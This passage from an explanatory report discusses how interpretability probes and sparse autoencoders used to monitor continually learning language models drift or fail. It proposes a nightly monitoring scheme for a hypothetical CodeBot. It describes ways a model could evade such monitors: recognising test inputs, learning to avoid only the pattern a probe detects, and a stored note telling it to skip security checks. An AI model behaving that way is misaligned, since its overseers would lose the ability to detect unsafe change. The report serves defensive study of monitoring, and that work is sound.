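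The two studies used different models, data and token positions, and neither shows which difference explains the disagreement. The kind of training may also matter. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations had barely changed, with cosines of at least 0.9998 between old and new. If the activations kept the same length, they drifted by at most 2 per cent. Composer is also trained by reinforcement learning, but its many small updates could add up to a much larger drift over a year.

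A probe can also keep its AUC and still fail as an alarm, because AUC does not depend on the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests and then replaced the model. In the worst case, replacing the Mistral 7B base model with its chat version raised the share flagged to 15.1 per cent, although AUC fell by less than 0.006.

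Such a jump can happen even if the probe ranks requests exactly as before. For normally distributed scores, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of requests lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9 per cent, but the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, stays the same.

The opposite failure, in which the probe misses more harmful requests, is worse for safety. Between two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful requests that the probe caught fell from 74 to 37 per cent. The false alarm rate changed by at least a factor of two in eight of nine comparisons that were mostly between a base model and its chat version. It changed that much in three of nine comparisons that were mostly between a chat model and an updated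 version of it. Continual learning is more like the second group, but Shire and Kim caution that the groups also differed in data and input format.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless requests brought the false alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first group. The reset is easy, but it can hide a real change. If an update made the model represent every request as less harmful, the reset would restore the false alarm rate and remove the most obvious sign of the problem. The developer should record how far the threshold moves at each reset and treat that movement as a measurement of change in the model.

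Duan proposes a repair with the same risk, which is to fit a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones so that the old probe works on them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by the fairly lenient standard of recovering half the lost AUC or reaching 0.70. Shire and Kim found that one version of such a map preserved AUC but left the false alarm rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. Because the map is meant to make the new activations look like the old ones, it may also remove part of the drift that the developer wants to see.

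### Whether old dictionaries still work

Early evidence mostly suggested that a sparse autoencoder trained on one version of a model still works on a later version. Tsatsos describes a 2024 test in which Kissane and colleagues applied a base model's sparse autoencoder to the chat version of Mistral 7B. The autoencoder preserved 98.85 per cent of the chat model's performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01 per cent for one trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly for an early Gemma model.

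Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated this kind of test on six models. The part of the activations that the base dictionary couldn't explain grew by about 5 per cent when they switched from web text to conversations, and by only another 2 to 3 per cent when they switched from the base model to the chat model. But the features were active in different places in the two versions. On the tokens where the activations differed most, only 10 to 50 per cent of the features active in either version were active in both.

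Researchers listed the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut that model's rate of safe answers from 100 to about 10 per cent, so these features had come to matter for refusal. A label based on what a feature responded to in the base model could now be badly misleading. Good reconstruction shows that the dictionary can still describe the activations, but somebody has to reread the texts that activate each feature to check that its label still fits.

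A newly trained dictionary can also differ from the old one when the model hasn't changed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same model and data with different random starting weights. When each dictionary had about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent were shared. A developer who treated every unmatched feature as a change in the model would report about 92,000 new features in an unchanged model.

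The disagreement depends on the size of the dictionary and on what counts as a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a strict test, in which two features match only if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both have a similarity above 0.7. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) used its own test and found that 91.8 per cent of features matched across seeds in a dictionary of 512, but only 54.5 per cent in one of 32,768. Finding rare, specific changes requires large dictionaries, which are the least reproducible.

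Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that unmatched features still tend to lie in the same low-dimensional regions from one run to the next, so they are not simply noise. Three features from one run can span the same three-dimensional space as three from another, even if no feature in one set points the same way as any in the other. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) supports this with graphs of how features affect one another. Replacing each feature from one run with a single feature from another reproduced about 25 per cent of the graph's squared size, while using combinations of up to 32 features reproduced 57 per cent. Tracking the total activity within a group of related features may therefore be safer than following each one separately.

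### Keeping, refitting or sharing the tool

A developer can keep one tool fixed, refit it at every checkpoint, or train one tool on all the checkpoints together.

| Policy | What it can hide | What it can falsely report | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tool | Concepts that the reference lacked | Weakening, when a representation has only rotated | One run of the fixed inputs per checkpoint |
| Refitted tool | Gradual change that the tool follows | New features that differ only by chance | New training for each checkpoint |
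| Shared tool | Rare changes crowded out by shared features | Old features that look new | Grows with the number of checkpoints |

The danger of refitting is easiest to see with a probe. Let w be the old direction and w′ the refitted one, scaled to the same length. Leaving out the offsets, the change in the score is

w′·h_new − w·h_ref = w·(h_new − h_ref) + (w′ − w)·h_new

The first term on the right is the model's movement along the old direction, and the second is the effect of changing the tool. Suppose harmful requests scored 6.0 on the reference model. On the new model, they score 4.0 with the old probe and 5.8 with the refitted one. The refitted score is only 0.2 below the reference because a fall of 2.0 along the old direction was mostly offset by a rise of 1.8 from refitting. The information may have moved without any loss, but a developer who saves only the refitted score wouldn't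 know there was anything to investigate.

Starting a new dictionary from the old one's weights instead of random weights should reduce chance differences between the two, and Anthropic's stage-wise diffing used this approach. It may also save money. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* reports that starting from a dictionary transferred from a smaller model can halve the cost of training one on a larger model. Nobody seems to have measured the saving for successive checkpoints, which should be more alike than models of different sizes.

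A shared dictionary, such as the crosscoders that Minder and colleagues studied, makes such matching unnecessary, but it covers only the checkpoints it was trained on. Each time the developer adds a checkpoint and retrains the dictionary, the features may change for every earlier checkpoint too. A shared dictionary is therefore better suited to occasional investigations than to daily monitoring. The fixed probe is the best choice for daily use, along with a refitted probe to check whether the fixed probe's direction is out of date.

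Another possibility is a probe that doesn't depend on the model's coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a text by how its activations relate to those of a fixed set of anchor texts in the same model. Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos used probes of this kind to reduce the loss of AUC after updates. As with CKA, though, a description that is unaffected by a shared rotation can also be unaffected by a shared shift that matters.

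### Limits, logs and separation

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its tested version, and testing it again if it goes further. Developers can already measure many distances, but they lack one that reliably tracks danger. A large drift can be harmless, as with the memory table in Wu's experiment, and a small one can weaken refusals. A limit is still useful as a reason to retest, because a false alarm then leads only to an unneeded round of tests. Treating the limit as proof that a model within it is safe would be much less sensible.

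The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model learns in deployment. A log of training data is simple to keep, but it is only useful if somebody can connect an example to a change in behaviour. Goodfire has done this for one round of training, in which OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used a probe to find the examples responsible, and removing them and retraining reduced the behaviour by 63 per cent, but they already knew which behaviour to trace. Over hundreds of rounds, the effect of an example might also depend on everything the model learned before it.

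A developer could instead separate stable parts of the model, which would contain its safe behaviour, from parts that learn. It is easy to check that the stable weights haven't changed, but harder to find out whether safe behaviour depends only on them. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) studied five open models and found that directions which strengthen safe behaviour also strengthen useful behaviour, which suggests that the two are hard to separate. SafeAnchor slowed the decline, which shows that partial protection is possible. But even frozen safety weights would receive different activations if earlier layers kept learning, so refusals could still fail.

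The most ambitious of these proposals is continuous certification, in which regulators could see a model's behaviour in real time. Like a drift limit, this depends on a missing measurement of which changes in the model's internal readings are dangerous. Regulators would need that measurement even if they could watch the readings live.

### Testing whole trajectories

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system changes over time as well as how it behaves at one moment. Before release, evaluators would put many copies through months of simulated use in a *trajectory sandbox*. Some copies would interact with ordinary users, some with hostile users, and some would choose their own tasks. At intervals, the evaluators would pause each copy's learning and test what it can do and tends to do.

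These runs would also provide training data for a *predictive monitor*. Each example would contain the system's state, the interactions that came next, and the behaviour that evaluators later measured. After release, the monitor would use a system's current state to forecast, say, its refusal rate in four weeks, with an estimate of the uncertainty. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't think this would require understanding the system's mechanisms. Internal readings could still make forecasting easier, because a few dozen measurements along known directions describe the state far more compactly than billions of weights.

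The closest existing example they cite is a model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. Nothing comparable seems to exist for weights that are updated over months of training, and there may be fundamental obstacles to building it. Small differences could grow so fast that forecasts become useless. If a difference doubled every week, it would grow from 0.1 per cent to about 100 per cent in ten weeks.

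Systems could also settle into several patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. Suppose 1 in 1,000 realistic histories leads to a harmful pattern. Evaluators who did 300 independent sandbox runs would have a 74 per cent chance of missing it, and they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Even if none of those runs showed the pattern, it could still exist.

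Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend designing systems that are easier to predict. An update rule could be *contractive*, meaning that two slightly different copies of a system become more alike when they have the same experiences. A system could also stop accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable, or pause and roll back its learning when a monitor can no longer track it. These proposals are sensible, but the last two require a way to tell when forecasts have become unreliable, and that method also has to be tested.

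### A scheme for a model updated every night

Suppose CodeBot gets new weights every night. A workable scheme might look like this, with invented numbers.

The developer chooses a fixed set of 1,000 texts in chat format, including harmful requests, harmless requests that sound alarming, and ordinary programming questions. Some of the harmful ones should read like casual messages, in case CodeBot learns to recognise tests. None of the texts may enter the training data. The developer keeps another 1,000 in reserve.

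Each night, the new version and the last fully tested version, which serves as the reference, process the same texts on the same server. The developer records the average change on the harmful requests along a harm direction and along some directions unrelated to safety, as well as the probability that CodeBot begins with a refusal. A fixed dictionary's reconstruction error can show changes that its features don't cover.

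As controls, the developer trains five separate chains of 30 nightly updates from the reference, using conversations that people have checked. Suppose the harm reading's nightly change averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the 150 steps are roughly independent, they give a fairly good estimate of ordinary nightly movement. But they give only five examples of the total movement after 30 nights. If those totals are normally distributed, their true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The controls also require five times as much training as the month they imitate. Some chains should include safety examples, because a routine safety repair might otherwise look like an emergency. Shire and Kim found that training on safety data shifted their probes' false alarm rates more than the same amount of general training.

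CodeBot's harm reading starts at 6 and falls by an average of 0.04 a night, which is less than one standard deviation. A CUSUM of the nightly falls, with k = 0.4 and h = 5, would raise an alarm after about 13 nights, when the reading is still near 5.5. If CodeBot starts complying with harmful requests at 3, the developer has about 62 nights left after the alarm. In a real model, nobody would know this threshold in advance. With independent readings, each direction would produce a false alarm roughly every 14 months.

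When the harm measurement falls between versions, the developer first checks the probe by repeating the measurement on the reserve texts and fitting a new probe. If the new probe works as well as the old one once did, and unrelated directions have moved as far as the harm direction, the representation has probably rotated. The developer then removes the old and refitted harm directions from each version's activations to see whether refusals still depend on them. Next, the developer tests the model's outputs, including those produced by amplifying the differences between the two versions. If these tests confirm a problem, the developer can use the logs to find conversations that may have caused it, then retrain a copy without them and see whether the fall disappears.

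During the investigation, the developer pauses CodeBot's learning and rolls customers back to the last fully tested version. This discards two weeks of useful learning, at least temporarily. Afterwards, the developer can retrain the tested version on the logged data without the harmful part. The retrained model needs new controls, and it becomes the new reference only after a full round of tests.

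Developers could build every part of this scheme today, but no study described here has run all of it over a long chain of updates. Most of the scheme's resources go to the controls and to the people who investigate alarms, while the nightly measurements need little.

### Separate weights for each user

If 10,000 customers each had their own CodeBot, the same alarm would go off falsely about 24 times a night for a single direction. Running five control chains for every copy would be infeasible. The copies could partly serve as controls for one another, since a copy would stand out if its harm reading had moved much further than the readings of similar customers' copies. That comparison would miss a change that affects all the copies, so the developer would still need to compare their average with the reference.

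The developer would also have to decide which copies to examine more closely. Duan trained a model to predict which probes would fail after an update. When only 30 per cent of cases could be checked, using its predictions to choose them found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did. The predictions cover only when a probe will become unreliable, so they can't be used to tell when a model will become dangerous.

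Wilf-Townsend (2025) adds in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that continuous monitoring of individual models could raise serious privacy concerns. A log of what a customer's model learned largely records what the customer said. If the weights are on the customer's own computer, the developer may not be able to inspect them.

### Learning outside the weights

If a system learns only in context or in an external store, its weights never change, so comparing them gives false reassurance. The developer has to save the store's files, and any cached activations that carry over between sessions, as part of each version.

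The developer can still compare activations by running the same request with CodeBot's notes from the reference date and again with today's notes. Any extra text changes activations, so the control is a set of harmless notes of similar length. If today's notes lower the harm reading much more than the harmless ones do, the developer can read today's notes and remove a few at a time to find the cause. The developer can also remove cached activations, but can't read them directly.

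In such a system, the fixed inputs can miss the effect of a note that they don't cause the system to load. Suppose CodeBot has 300 notes and loads the five most relevant to each request. A note with an instruction to skip security checks for one client will affect only the requests for which CodeBot loads it. The developer could write a test request for every note, or put each note into the context directly, although that doesn't show how notes work in combination.

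### When the model learns from its monitor

Monitoring becomes less reliable if its results influence training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, explore probes as training signals but warn that a monitor may stop being reliable once it becomes a training target. The model could learn to avoid the unwanted behaviour or only the internal pattern that the probe detects, and the probe's readings would look equally good in both cases.

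Keeping the probe out of the training reward doesn't completely prevent selection for changes that the probe misses. If the developer discards every update that sets off the alarm, some of the remaining updates will be harmless, but others will have changed the model in a way the probe doesn't detect. A few rollbacks a year create little selection pressure, but automatically rejecting thousands of updates could create a lot.

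A model made safer by training against a probe may also lose that safety as it keeps learning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that such models lost the added safety after further fine-tuning on harmless data, while a conventionally trained chat model kept most of its safety.

The developer can reduce the risk by keeping some probes and test texts out of both training and routine decisions about updates. If the daily probe's readings stay steady while a reserved probe's readings change, the daily probe may no longer be measuring what it used to. But each time the developer acts on the reserved probe's readings, that probe also influences which updates are kept, so the developer has to use it sparingly and eventually replace it.
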